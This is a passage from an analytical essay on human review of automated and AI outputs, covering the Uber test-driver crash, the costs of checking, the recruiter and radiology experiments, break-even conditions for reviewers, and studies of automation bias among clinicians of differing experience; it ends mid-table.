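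Both sides can cite this case. Riess and Sottile report in *Uber self-driving car test driver pleads guilty to endangerment* that federal investigators named Vasquez's failure as the main cause. They found that she was watching television on her phone, which is more than a lapse of attention after a long, uneventful drive. Her lawyers argued that Uber should share responsibility because it had not required a second employee in the car and had left the emergency braking off, according to IoT World Today's *Uber Driver Pleads Guilty in Self-Driving Crash*. Given Bainbridge's argument, Uber could have predicted that some drivers would stop watching, and it had disabled equipment that might have made up for their inattention. Uber therefore shares the blame with Vasquez.

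Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, extends the criticism from employers to lawmakers. He examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Green found that these policies rarely cite evidence that oversight works, and that most of the research suggests people cannot oversee algorithms reliably. AHRQ raises the same concern about medicine, where human review assumes that people check AI output effectively and consistently.

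Green also argues that ineffective oversight is worse than none. It makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and when the algorithm causes harm, it lets the agency and the vendor blame a junior official for not catching the error. He would require an agency to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using it.

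Even unreliable reviewers catch some errors, so the evidence does not show that human review is worthless. But it puts the burden of proof on the agency. An employer who relies on a check without knowing how many errors it catches has weak grounds for blaming the person who missed one.

### What a check costs

Simple arithmetic shows why people check less as machines improve. Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and finds half of all errors. If the machine is wrong 20% of the time, 100 outputs contain 20 errors. Checking them all takes 500 minutes and catches 10, so each error caught costs 50 minutes. If the machine is wrong 1% of the time, the same 500 minutes catches half an error on average, so each error caught costs 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. In general, the cost is

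t / (e × d)

where t is the time per check, e the machine's error rate and d the share of errors that a check detects. A reviewer who did nothing but check for eight hours a day would catch almost ten errors a day from the first machine and about one every two days from the second. The figure of 1,000 minutes may be too low, because people tend to miss rare errors more often. If the reviewer found only a quarter of them, each would cost 2,000 minutes.

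Seventeen hours of checking is worthwhile if it saves a patient's life, but not if it only corrects a typing error in a memo. But the reviewer spends the time and the patient suffers the harm, so a reviewer who considers only their own interests will check too little. The employer's decisions can matter even more. A reviewer who must approve 120 outputs in an eight-hour shift has 4 minutes for each, so even a conscientious reviewer can't give every output a 5-minute check.

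Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, turned this reasoning into a mathematical model of hiring. Each candidate is either good or bad, and a machine gives the recruiter a score s between 0 and 1. High scores are more common for good candidates, to a degree set by the machine's precision, a. At a = 1 the score contains no information, and as a rises it becomes a near-perfect guide. If a share p of all candidates are good, the probability that a candidate with score s is good is

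p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter can follow the score or investigate. Investigating always reveals the truth but has a cost, C, measured as a fraction of the value of a correct decision. Investigating is therefore worthwhile only when the probability lies between C and 1 − C. Outside that range, the risk of a mistake from following the score is smaller than the cost of investigating.

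The table gives the calculation for a case in which half the candidates are good and investigating subtracts a tenth of the value of a correct decision (p = 0.5, C = 0.1).

| Precision (a) | Machine's accuracy alone | Candidates not investigated | Accuracy of final decisions | Value per decision, minus cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 75% | 20% | 99.0% | 0.91 |
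| 3 | 87.5% | 59% | 98.4% | 0.94 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 90% | 99.3% | 0.98 |

Replacing the 75% machine with the 87.5% machine makes the final decisions slightly worse, because the recruiter investigates about half as many candidates. An even better machine would reverse the loss. This dip is Dell'Acqua's main theoretical result. The last column, which he does not calculate, matters more for the question of fault. It rises throughout, so the recruiter who checks less is responding sensibly to a better machine. Calling the reduced checking negligent requires a reason why the recruiter should give errors more weight, such as the harm they do to other people.

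To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 resumes each. He built the resumes from an international survey that measured people's mathematical ability, and asked the recruiters to select candidates on that ability alone, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters worked either with no AI or with an algorithm that was right 75%, 85% or 100% of the time. He told them how accurate their algorithm was, gave them practice with feedback, and paid a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The results cover the last 32 resumes and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

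| | No AI | 75% algorithm | 85% algorithm | Perfect predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per resume | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concluded that recruiters with the better of the two imperfect algorithms were less accurate. The evidence for this is weak. The difference in correct decisions was one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.5). Recruiters with the worse algorithm did better only on a ten-point scale that also took account of how confident they were, and that result was borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

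The evidence on effort is stronger, but it doesn't quite fit the image of recruiters falling asleep. Recruiters with the 85% algorithm spent about as long on each resume as those with no AI, while those with the 75% algorithm spent 10 seconds longer. The 75% group did not open significantly more sections of the resumes, so they may have spent the extra time deciding whether to believe the algorithm.

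A recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the 85% algorithm would have been right 85% of the time, but the recruiters who used it were right only 74% of the time. The main problem was under-reliance. In the model, a recruiter who investigates always finds the truth, so unjustified distrust of the machine either helps or does no harm. But real recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time, so overruling the 85% algorithm usually made things worse.

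The experiment therefore supports the view that people adjust their effort to what they know about a machine, which makes effort partly the employer's responsibility. It does not show that the lower effort caused more mistakes, and it gives employers little reason to choose a worse machine on purpose. Bainbridge had already warned that artificially increasing a computer's failures would destroy operators' trust in it. She also cited a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

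### A duty to do dull work

Those who blame the reviewer can accept this arithmetic and still reject it as an excuse. Professionals accept a duty to check even when checking is dull. A hospital pays a radiologist to examine the thousandth normal scan as well as the first. When it sets up the work, the hospital should decide whether checking is worth 1,000 minutes per error. A radiologist who privately decides that it isn't, and signs the report anyway, misleads everyone who relies on the signature. This is worse when errors are rare, because other staff have probably stopped looking for them.

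This reply works well when each case requires a separate decision. A doctor approving a prescription can open the allergy record every time, even if it rarely shows a problem. The reply works less well for a safety driver who must watch an empty road for hours, because nobody can have a duty to do what people cannot do. The driver has a more limited duty not to make matters worse by watching television, and to tell her employer if she cannot stay alert.

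The same applies to a reviewer with 4 minutes for a 5-minute check. They could report the problem or refuse to sign, and keeping quiet would be their own failure. But speaking up may achieve little. Elish describes the managers at Three Mile Island as part of a culture that treated safety regulations as empty bureaucracy. A junior employee who objects in such a place may be replaced by someone who doesn't.

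### Holding the errors fixed

These accounts make different predictions, but most experiments change too many things at once to show which account is right. For example, Dell'Acqua's two imperfect algorithms made different mistakes, so the recruiters who used them differed in both how often they saw errors and which errors they saw.

A better experiment would keep the errors the same and vary the review conditions. Researchers could mix ten wrong outputs with 40 correct ones for some reviewers and 990 correct ones for others, giving error rates of 20% and 1%. They could also assign time limits at random and tell reviewers that the outputs came from either an AI system or a colleague. Another group would judge the same cases unaided.

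If wrong information is to blame whatever its source, reviewers should do worse than the unaided group by about the same amount under either label. If the job is to blame, nearly everyone should catch fewer of the ten errors when errors are rarer or time is short. If individual carelessness is to blame, some reviewers should catch most of the errors while others with the same training, cases and time catch few. Ten wrong outputs per person would reveal these differences much better than the two that Gaube and colleagues used. All three effects could well appear together, and then their relative sizes would matter.

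Existing studies cover parts of this design. Gaube and colleagues varied the source but not the workload. Shaw and Nave kept the source the same, varied the time limit, and found that haste did harm. Their result fits the view that working conditions matter, although solving a few puzzles differs from reviewing loan applications for a year.

Employers could collect better evidence by planting known errors in real work and counting how many their reviewers catch, with safeguards to stop the errors reaching a patient or customer. The planted errors would have to be few, because Bainbridge's warning about trust applies here too. If a hospital found that nearly all its doctors missed the same planted error, it would have little reason to discipline one doctor for missing a real one.

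## The view that human review should be limited

Some critics of human review argue that once a machine is accurate enough, reviewers do more harm by replacing correct outputs with wrong ones than they prevent by catching errors. They conclude that people should decide only the cases in which they improve on the machine's output. A hospital that tests its reviewers by planting errors can't measure this harm, because it learns only how many errors they catch and not how often they change a correct output to a wrong one.

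Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* that takes this view. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and his three co-authors predict that AI could be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. They expect that doctors assigned to correct its errors will make its results worse. Two co-authors have a financial interest in the question. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI venture, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and in OpenAI.

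### The condition for review to help

Suppose the machine is right with probability a. The reviewer corrects a share c of its wrong outputs and spoils a share s of its right ones. The final decision is right if the machine was right and the reviewer left its output alone, or if the machine was wrong and the reviewer corrected it. The accuracy of the two together is therefore

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

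The machine alone would have an accuracy of a. Subtracting that shows that review helps only if

(1 − a)c > as

The table applies this to a reviewer who corrects 40% of the machine's errors and spoils 3% of its correct outputs.

| Machine's accuracy | Errors corrected per 100 cases | Correct outputs spoiled per 100 cases | Effect of review, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.0 | 2.40 | +5.60 |
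| 90% | 4.0 | 2.70 | +1.30 |
| 95% | 2.0 | 2.85 | −0.85 |
| 99% | 0.4 | 2.97 | −2.57 |

Review breaks even when the machine's accuracy is c / (c + s), which is 93% for this reviewer. Above that, review adds more errors than it removes, even though the reviewer is as skilled and careful as before. Breaking even gets harder as the machine gets more accurate. If a machine is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who spoils just 1% of its correct outputs has to correct 99% of its errors to break even.

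In the earlier example of 200 cases, the reader corrected half of the machine's errors and spoiled 3.3% of its correct outputs, which puts the break-even point at almost 94%. The machine was right only 90% of the time, so review helped.

In practice, c and s probably change as the machine improves. The errors that remain may be harder to spot, and people who trust the machine more will override it less often, which lowers both numbers. A reviewer who never overrides the machine doesn't reduce accuracy, but the employer is paying for a review that has no effect.

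### Experiments on people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations.

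The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so most of these experiments tested human review of some kind.

Two tasks from one of the experiments show that the AI's accuracy alone does not determine whether human review helps. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI's own score. On birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. By the formula above, the people classifying birds must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, while those judging hotel reviews must have rejected at least 5% of its correct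 answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

These experiments mostly predate modern chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI and found a similar pattern. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone. The agents may also have misread some studies, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

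In medicine, Liu and colleagues reviewed 52 studies in 2025. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, they found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that clinicians with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. Emanuel and his co-authors cite the review in support of their argument. However, a clinician working with AI can fail to beat the AI alone without doing worse than it, so the review is weaker evidence than they need. Liu and colleagues also found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other.

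*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and attributes the poor results to experiments that gave too little attention to whether people could learn. If that is right, c and s can improve with practice, and a laboratory result should not determine who works without supervision for years. A person who gets a poor result may also have had something to contribute. In the randomised study that *First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports, doctors who used an AI assistant for clinical consultations still scored below the leading LLMs working alone, and they often left out the assistant's good recommendations. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than the assistant and higher than they actually did.

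### Two readers of the same shadow

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at why people make poor use of good advice. The researchers asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. For some cases the radiologists also saw an AI's estimates, for some the patient's clinical history, and for others both or neither. The AI had only the X-ray. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

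The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its estimates, they moved their own about 18% of the way toward the AI's, but did not become more accurate on average. They improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and got worse when it was unsure. The clinical history reduced their errors by 4%, which suggests that people can contribute something the AI lacks.

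Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how a radiologist combines the two opinions. It uses odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

Here b is the weight radiologists give the AI's evidence, and d is the weight they give their own reading. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its estimate would be if the patient had the condition than if not. An ideal reasoner gives both a weight of 1 and counts only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own reading. In the model that fitted best, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own opinion, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it was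 based on the same image as their own reading.

A hypothetical case shows how these two mistakes interact. A condition affects 10% of patients. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 20%. The AI says 30%, based only on the same shadow. The radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 20%. Treating the AI's estimate as fully independent evidence would raise the probability to 49%. A radiologist with the estimated weights would go up to about 30%, and telling this radiologist to trust the AI more would move the estimate even further from 20%.

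A person can therefore undervalue a machine in general and still be misled by it in a particular case, so the reviewer's mistake is hard to describe as either too much trust or too little. Reviewers go wrong because they don't know how much of the AI's evidence they already have, and few people could work that out from a number on a screen.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's estimate, the cost of a radiologist's time and the cost of a missed diagnosis. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide nearly every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's estimate. If the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, it would have been best to show them the estimate in many more cases. The AI was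 an image classifier from 2019, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the finding applies to generative AI.

### Dividing the cases

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who objected to the term "automation bias", propose four zones for dividing work between clinicians and AI. In the human-dominant zone, the clinician decides. In the AI-dominant zone, the AI decides without a clinician. In hybrid review, the familiar arrangement, a clinician checks the AI's output. In disagreement resolution, people focus on the cases where the clinician and the AI differ.

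Tasks can be assigned to these zones according to whether review helps. A task belongs in the AI-dominant zone if reviewers introduce more errors than they correct, and in hybrid review if they correct more than they introduce. The human-dominant zone suits tasks that clinicians do better than the AI and in which the AI's advice would mislead them more than it helped. The same task can fall in different zones for different patients, as Agarwal and colleagues found for X-rays.

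Disagreement resolution can work well because it keeps the judgements separate. Suppose two clinicians each diagnose a case without seeing the AI's answer, and each is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that there are only two possible answers, that all errors are independent, and that the AI's answer stands unless both clinicians disagree with it. The clinicians will correct 64% of the AI's errors (0.8 × 0.8) and overturn 4% of its correct answers (0.2 × 0.2), so they will improve on any AI that is less than 94% accurate. A single clinician whose answer always replaced the AI's would improve on it only if it were less than 80% accurate. The second clinician is needed only when the first disagrees with the AI, which saves time.

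Real errors are not independent, as the two readings of one shadow show, so the true benefit will be smaller. Even so, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond AI advice* that people and AI were more accurate when their independent judgements were combined than when the AI acted as an adviser. People and AI do seem to make different enough errors for this to be useful. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, from analytica-world, describes a study of more than 2,100 vignettes, which are written patient cases used in place of real patients. Groups of AI models outperformed 85% of the human diagnosticians, but people often knew the right diagnosis when the AI failed.

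Breast screening has gone furthest in testing limited human review. Many programmes have two people read each mammogram, so AI could replace one of them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the MASAI trial, the first randomised trial of AI in a screening programme. The AI sent higher-risk scans to two radiologists and the rest to one. This approach found more cancers with less work for radiologists and no rise in false positives. But at least one radiologist still read every scan. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research up to 2025, concludes that the evidence needed to let AI replace the radiologist "has not been produced".

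In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested a Google system in place of the second reader on the past mammograms of 45,602 women in Britain. If the AI disagreed with the first reader, a pair of readers looked at the case again and made the final decision, a step called arbitration. One of the two screening centres also arbitrated cases that both readers wanted to recall for further tests.

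The process detected 49.2% of the cancers with the AI, compared with 48.0% with two human readers. Both figures look low because they count cancers that appeared up to 39 months later, many of which nobody could have seen at the time. The AI also reduced human readings by 46% but led to 53% more arbitrations.

The figures from before and after arbitration are the closest thing here to a measurement of c and s. Recalling every woman whom either the AI or the first reader had flagged would have detected 65.4% of the cancers, but with many false alarms. The published percentages imply that arbitration spared about 3,900 healthy women a recall and dismissed about 117 women with cancer. The pair overruled the AI's recall of 93 women with cancer. The original screening had detected 13 of those cancers, and the other 80 were found later.

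It would be unfair to count all 93 as correct answers that people spoiled. Experts had marked the cancer's location in 84 of the women, and the AI had highlighted the wrong place in 36 of those 84. Recalling those 36 might still have led to a diagnosis, but the arbiters had good reason to reject what the AI showed them. In another 24 of the 84, the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else. The study used old scans, so the arbiters' decisions affected nobody's care. Several of its authors worked for Google.

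### Severe errors and unfamiliar clinics

Accuracy treats all errors alike, which is a serious weakness in an argument for removing reviewers. A missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary second scan. If H is the average harm that a correction prevents and K is the average harm that a spoiled output causes, the condition becomes

(1 − a)cH > asK

In the table's example of a 95% accurate machine, the reviewer corrects 2 errors and introduces 2.85 new ones per 100 cases. Review is still worthwhile if the corrected errors are on average more than 1.43 times as harmful as the new ones. That could easily be true if the machine's errors include dangerous ones that any doctor would notice, such as a tenfold overdose.

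However, weighing errors by harm does not always favour the reviewer. Arbitration in the British study prevented about 33 false alarms for each woman with cancer whom it dismissed. The reviewers corrected many mild errors but introduced a few that could be grave, so whether this was a good trade depends on how many unnecessary recalls one earlier diagnosis is worth.

The machine's accuracy in a particular clinic is also uncertain. Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations on AI in breast imaging, describes a review in which AI beat human readers in reader studies but only matched them on scans from consecutive patients in screening programmes. The review of mammography research up to 2025 estimates that AI working alone scores 0.89 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but predicts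 a score anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96 for a new programme. Fournel, Feragen and Tolsgaard (2026), in *Risks of automation in medicine*, add that researchers hardly ever publish negative results about medical AI, so the published averages may be too high.

Small differences in accuracy can reverse the decision. If a machine is 95% accurate in its maker's tests but 90% accurate in a local clinic, the reviewer in the table would lower accuracy by 0.85 points in the tests but raise it by 1.3 points in the clinic. To notice the difference, a clinic that had removed its reviewers would have to keep checking a sample of cases, which is still human review, although much less of it.

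### Someone to answer to the patient

The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians both hold that AI should support doctors, not replace them. One reason is that a harmed patient needs a person who can explain the decision and take responsibility for it. The law also requires a human reviewer in some settings.

This objection is strong, but it does not require someone to approve every output. A hospital can take responsibility for equipment whose individual readings nobody checks, and a doctor can reopen a case when a patient questions it. A reviewer who rarely catches errors may only provide someone to blame, as with the government algorithms that Green studied. Researchers have little evidence on what patients gain from either arrangement. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that the studies often discussed accountability and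 patient safety but rarely tested them.

### Measuring corrections and spoiled outputs

A clinic could estimate c and s by recording the AI's original output and the final decision, then using later tests and follow-up to check whether each was correct. The follow-up has to include cases in which the reviewer and the AI agreed, because otherwise an error that both made would count as a success. It also has to include patients whom the reviewer sent home against the AI's advice, or the clinic would miss many of the correct outputs its reviewers had spoiled.

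The clinic should break down its results by the AI's confidence level, since a reviewer may be useless on cases the AI is sure about and essential on the rest. It should also count severe errors separately, and measure again after it changes who decides which cases. Agarwal and colleagues warn that people may expect harder cases once they know the AI is handling the easy ones, and this could change how often they override it.

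The most direct test would randomly assign suitable cases either to the AI alone or to the AI with a reviewer. As a safeguard, a second person could read the AI-only cases before any delay could harm the patient, and the researchers would still score the AI's original decision. The trial would have to be large, because a 95% accurate AI makes only about 50 errors in 1,000 cases for a reviewer to correct. Even if researchers could compare decisions with and without review on the same cases, they would need roughly 2,600 cases for the margin of error to be smaller than a loss of 0.85 points. Severe errors are rarer, so many clinics would have to pool their records to find out how many their reviewers catch.

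## How often clinicians follow wrong output, and whether experience protects them

If reviewers follow wrong output because they lack skill, experienced reviewers should follow it less often. A hospital that let a junior doctor check AI output alone would then deserve much of the blame for the errors the doctor missed. But if wrong output misleads senior doctors just as often, having them check it instead will achieve little. Several experiments have compared junior and senior clinicians, mostly on medical images.

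### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they presented as an AI system. The researchers chose which suggestions were wrong. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but those for 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes in the table come from a press release by the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

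| Experience | Readers | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, did much better than the others but still gave more wrong answers than right ones. There were only five of them, but judging by the published averages and spreads, their 26-point lead over the inexperienced readers is too large to be due to chance. The 5-point gap between the inexperienced and moderately experienced readers could easily be due to chance.

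Radiologists in this experiment could give a wrong answer without missing a cancer, because they had to place each mammogram on the BI-RADS scale (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System), which runs from 1 to 5 for a completed assessment. Category 1 means that the mammogram is normal, 2 that it shows something harmless, 3 that the finding is probably harmless, 4 that it is suspicious and 5 that it is very likely cancer. Women in category 1 or 2 normally return to routine screening, those in category 3 have another scan within months, and those in category 4 or 5 have a biopsy.

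Confusing category 1 with 2, or 4 with 5, rarely changes what happens to the patient. Moving a harmless finding from 2 to 4 leads to an unnecessary biopsy. Moving a cancer from 4 to 3 delays the diagnosis, and moving it to 2 may mean that nobody finds it until the next screening. The accuracy figures count all these errors equally. The groups differed most clearly when the suggested category was too high. On the researchers' measure of bias, inexperienced readers scored 4.0 for these cases, moderately experienced readers 2.4 and very experienced readers 1.2. Experience therefore seems to have protected women from false alarms, but these results are weaker evidence about missed cancers.

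### What the experts had to lose

Nobody in the experiment read mammograms without suggestions, so it does not show how much harm the wrong ones did. A simple model gives a rough idea. Suppose a reader adopts the suggestion with probability w, whatever their own opinion, and otherwise decides alone with accuracy u. The reader's accuracy is then

w + (1 − w)u with a right suggestion

(1 − w)u with a wrong suggestion

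Subtracting the second from the first leaves w, and u follows from either line. This gives the following estimates for the three groups.

| Experience | Adopts the suggestion (w) | Accuracy alone (u) | Gain from a right suggestion | Loss from a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 60% | 49% | 30 points | 30 points |
| Moderately experienced | 57% | 57% | 24 points | 32 points |
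| Very experienced | 37% | 72% | 10 points | 26 points |

On these estimates, very experienced readers followed the suggestions much less often than beginners did, but a wrong suggestion lowered their accuracy almost as much, because they would have answered more cases correctly without it. Much of their advantage in the original results would then come from being better at reading mammograms, with or without a machine.

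The model is crude. Readers probably defer more when they are unsure, in which case wrong suggestions turn fewer correct answers into errors than the table shows. The model also assumes that the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder than the other 28.

### Residents who stopped believing the machine

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) report a much more encouraging result in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. They gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast cases, written by ChatGPT and checked by two radiologists. Each case described the patient and the scan in words and gave an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Each case had two versions, one with a reasonable estimate and one with an estimate that was off by 33 to 80 percentage points, and each resident saw only one version. Because the same cases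 appeared with right and wrong estimates, differences in difficulty can't explain the results.

Ten of the residents were in their first three years of training. They recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was correct and 45.3% when it was wrong. For cancers, the share fell from 92% to 48%. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. Their accuracy barely changed, from 90.7% with correct estimates to 89.3% with wrong ones.

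The senior residents did notice the errors. On a scale of 1 to 5, their median confidence in the AI's estimate was 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong. The junior residents' median fell only from 4 to 3. This is the best evidence in these studies that experience can help people tell good output from bad, rather than just lead them to ignore the AI. But correct estimates did not visibly help the senior residents, and because the study had no unaided group, it is unclear whether they gained anything from the AI.

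Residents followed the AI to the wrong next step in 19.4% of the cases in which its estimate was wrong but they chose the right BI-RADS category. They had read these cases correctly, so lack of skill at interpreting the findings cannot explain the errors. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues suggest that residents were handing over responsibility for the decision, although some may not have known what the category required.

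### Ten wrong suggestions about autism

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested 21 clinicians, 11 of whom had completed their medical training. Each read the records of four real children and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the children, software underlined relevant behaviour in the record and suggested a diagnosis. The clinicians were right in 62.5% of cases when the suggestion was right and in 40.0% when it was wrong.

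The second figure is based on only ten decisions. Clinicians still in training got none of their four right, while fully trained clinicians got four of six. Leroy and colleagues treat this as a sign that training protects people. It may well, but even if training made no difference, all four correct decisions would fall to the trained clinicians about 7% of the time. When the suggestion was right, the trained clinicians were right in only nine of 16 cases, compared with 11 of 16 for the trainees. If that difference is real, the trained clinicians' scepticism also led them to reject some good advice.

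Without the software, the clinicians were right 66.7% of the time, more often than with right suggestions. The cases differed, so this doesn't show that right suggestions did harm. The results can be compared directly for one child, named River in the study. The software wrongly suggested that River did not have autism, and two of the six clinicians who saw this suggestion made the right decision, compared with three of the six who read the record without it. The record even contained a sentence, left in by mistake, saying that River had autism. Most of the errors on this case probably had little to do with the software.

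Clinicians could also move a slider that made the software stricter or more lenient, which could change its suggestion. The wrong suggestions in the results are therefore only the ones it displayed at first.

### Pathologists against the clock

The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues used a real AI system, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others. More than half of the 28 participants had over 15 years of experience. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. Overestimates can be serious because a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells may come back falsely negative.

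Participants went from right to wrong in 38 of 560 assessments and from wrong to right in 29. So at this threshold the AI caused slightly more errors than it corrected, although on average it brought participants' estimates closer to the truth.

More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's figure) to 1 (adopting it), reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up across four bands of experience, from under five years to over 15. That implies a difference of about 0.18 between the least and most experienced bands, compared with an overall average of 0.51. Only two participants had under five years of experience, so the estimate for beginners is rough. The measure also combines reliance on right and wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues point out that experienced pathologists may be safer from the AI's errors but also make less use of its good advice.

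Half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. Negative consultations occurred in 19 of 280 cases in each condition, with and without the countdown. The errors in those cases averaged 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but the difference could be chance, because each average comes from only 19 cases that varied widely.

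The evidence that people rely on the AI more when rushed is firmer. Average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when participants faced a countdown. This may be reasonable, because the countdown increased their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points when they worked alone, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 when they had the AI. A countdown is also a poor imitation of a busy laboratory, where the pressure comes from the number of samples waiting.

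### Readers with no experience at all

School students are a useful comparison because they have no medical skill to protect them. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 students aged 15 to 18 to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with an AI and once without it, in random order and four weeks apart. The AI was wrong on 15 of the 50 images. In the AI session, students answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs.

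Seeing the AI's answer led students to correct 184 wrong answers and change 59 right ones to wrong ones, out of 2,550 readings. The AI was wrong in 765 readings, so students gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in at most 8% of those 765. Their final answer matched the AI's wrong answer in about 400 readings, but in most of these they had made the same mistake before seeing the AI's answer.

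These figures depend on who decides which answers are wrong. The researchers first used the labels in a public collection of X-rays, then asked a radiologist and two residents to grade the images again. This panel judged 23 of the 50 images too ambiguous to label. On the other 27, students changed wrong answers to right ones 61 times and right answers to wrong ones 40 times. Measured over-reliance fell from 15.6% of readings to 7.8%, partly because the ambiguous images were excluded and partly because the panel disagreed with some of the original labels.

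The panel's members also often disagreed with each other, so their grades may be no closer to the truth. Other studies have the same problem. The diagnoses in the invented breast cases were based only on the opinion of the two radiologists who had checked them, with no biopsy results to confirm them.

### Cancers that the computer did not mark

All of these experiments gave reviewers an explicit answer to accept or reject. Computer-aided detection (CAD), an older technology, instead marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. If CAD doesn't mark a cancer, the reader must find it without a prompt.

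Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, tested whether readers make omission errors when CAD marks are missing. Twenty readers looked at 60 sets of mammograms with CAD and decided which women to recall for further tests. Thirty of the sets contained cancer, and the researchers had chosen these so that CAD had given incorrect output for half of them. Another 19 readers judged the same 60 sets without CAD.

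Readers with CAD detected significantly fewer of the cancers than readers without it, and the difference was largest for the cancers that CAD had failed to mark correctly. The missing marks probably misled some readers. The two groups consisted of different people, so one could have been more skilled, but a difference in skill alone would not obviously make the gap largest where CAD had failed.

AuntMinnieEurope's *cars report cad prompts range of behaviors in readers* describes further work by Alberdi's team on data in which CAD had no net effect on lesion detection. The team found that CAD had helped in some cases and harmed in others, depending on how difficult the case was and how good the reader was at detecting cancer. Some readers may therefore do better without CAD even when its average effect is zero.

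### Why the results differ so much

| Study | Readers | Task | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
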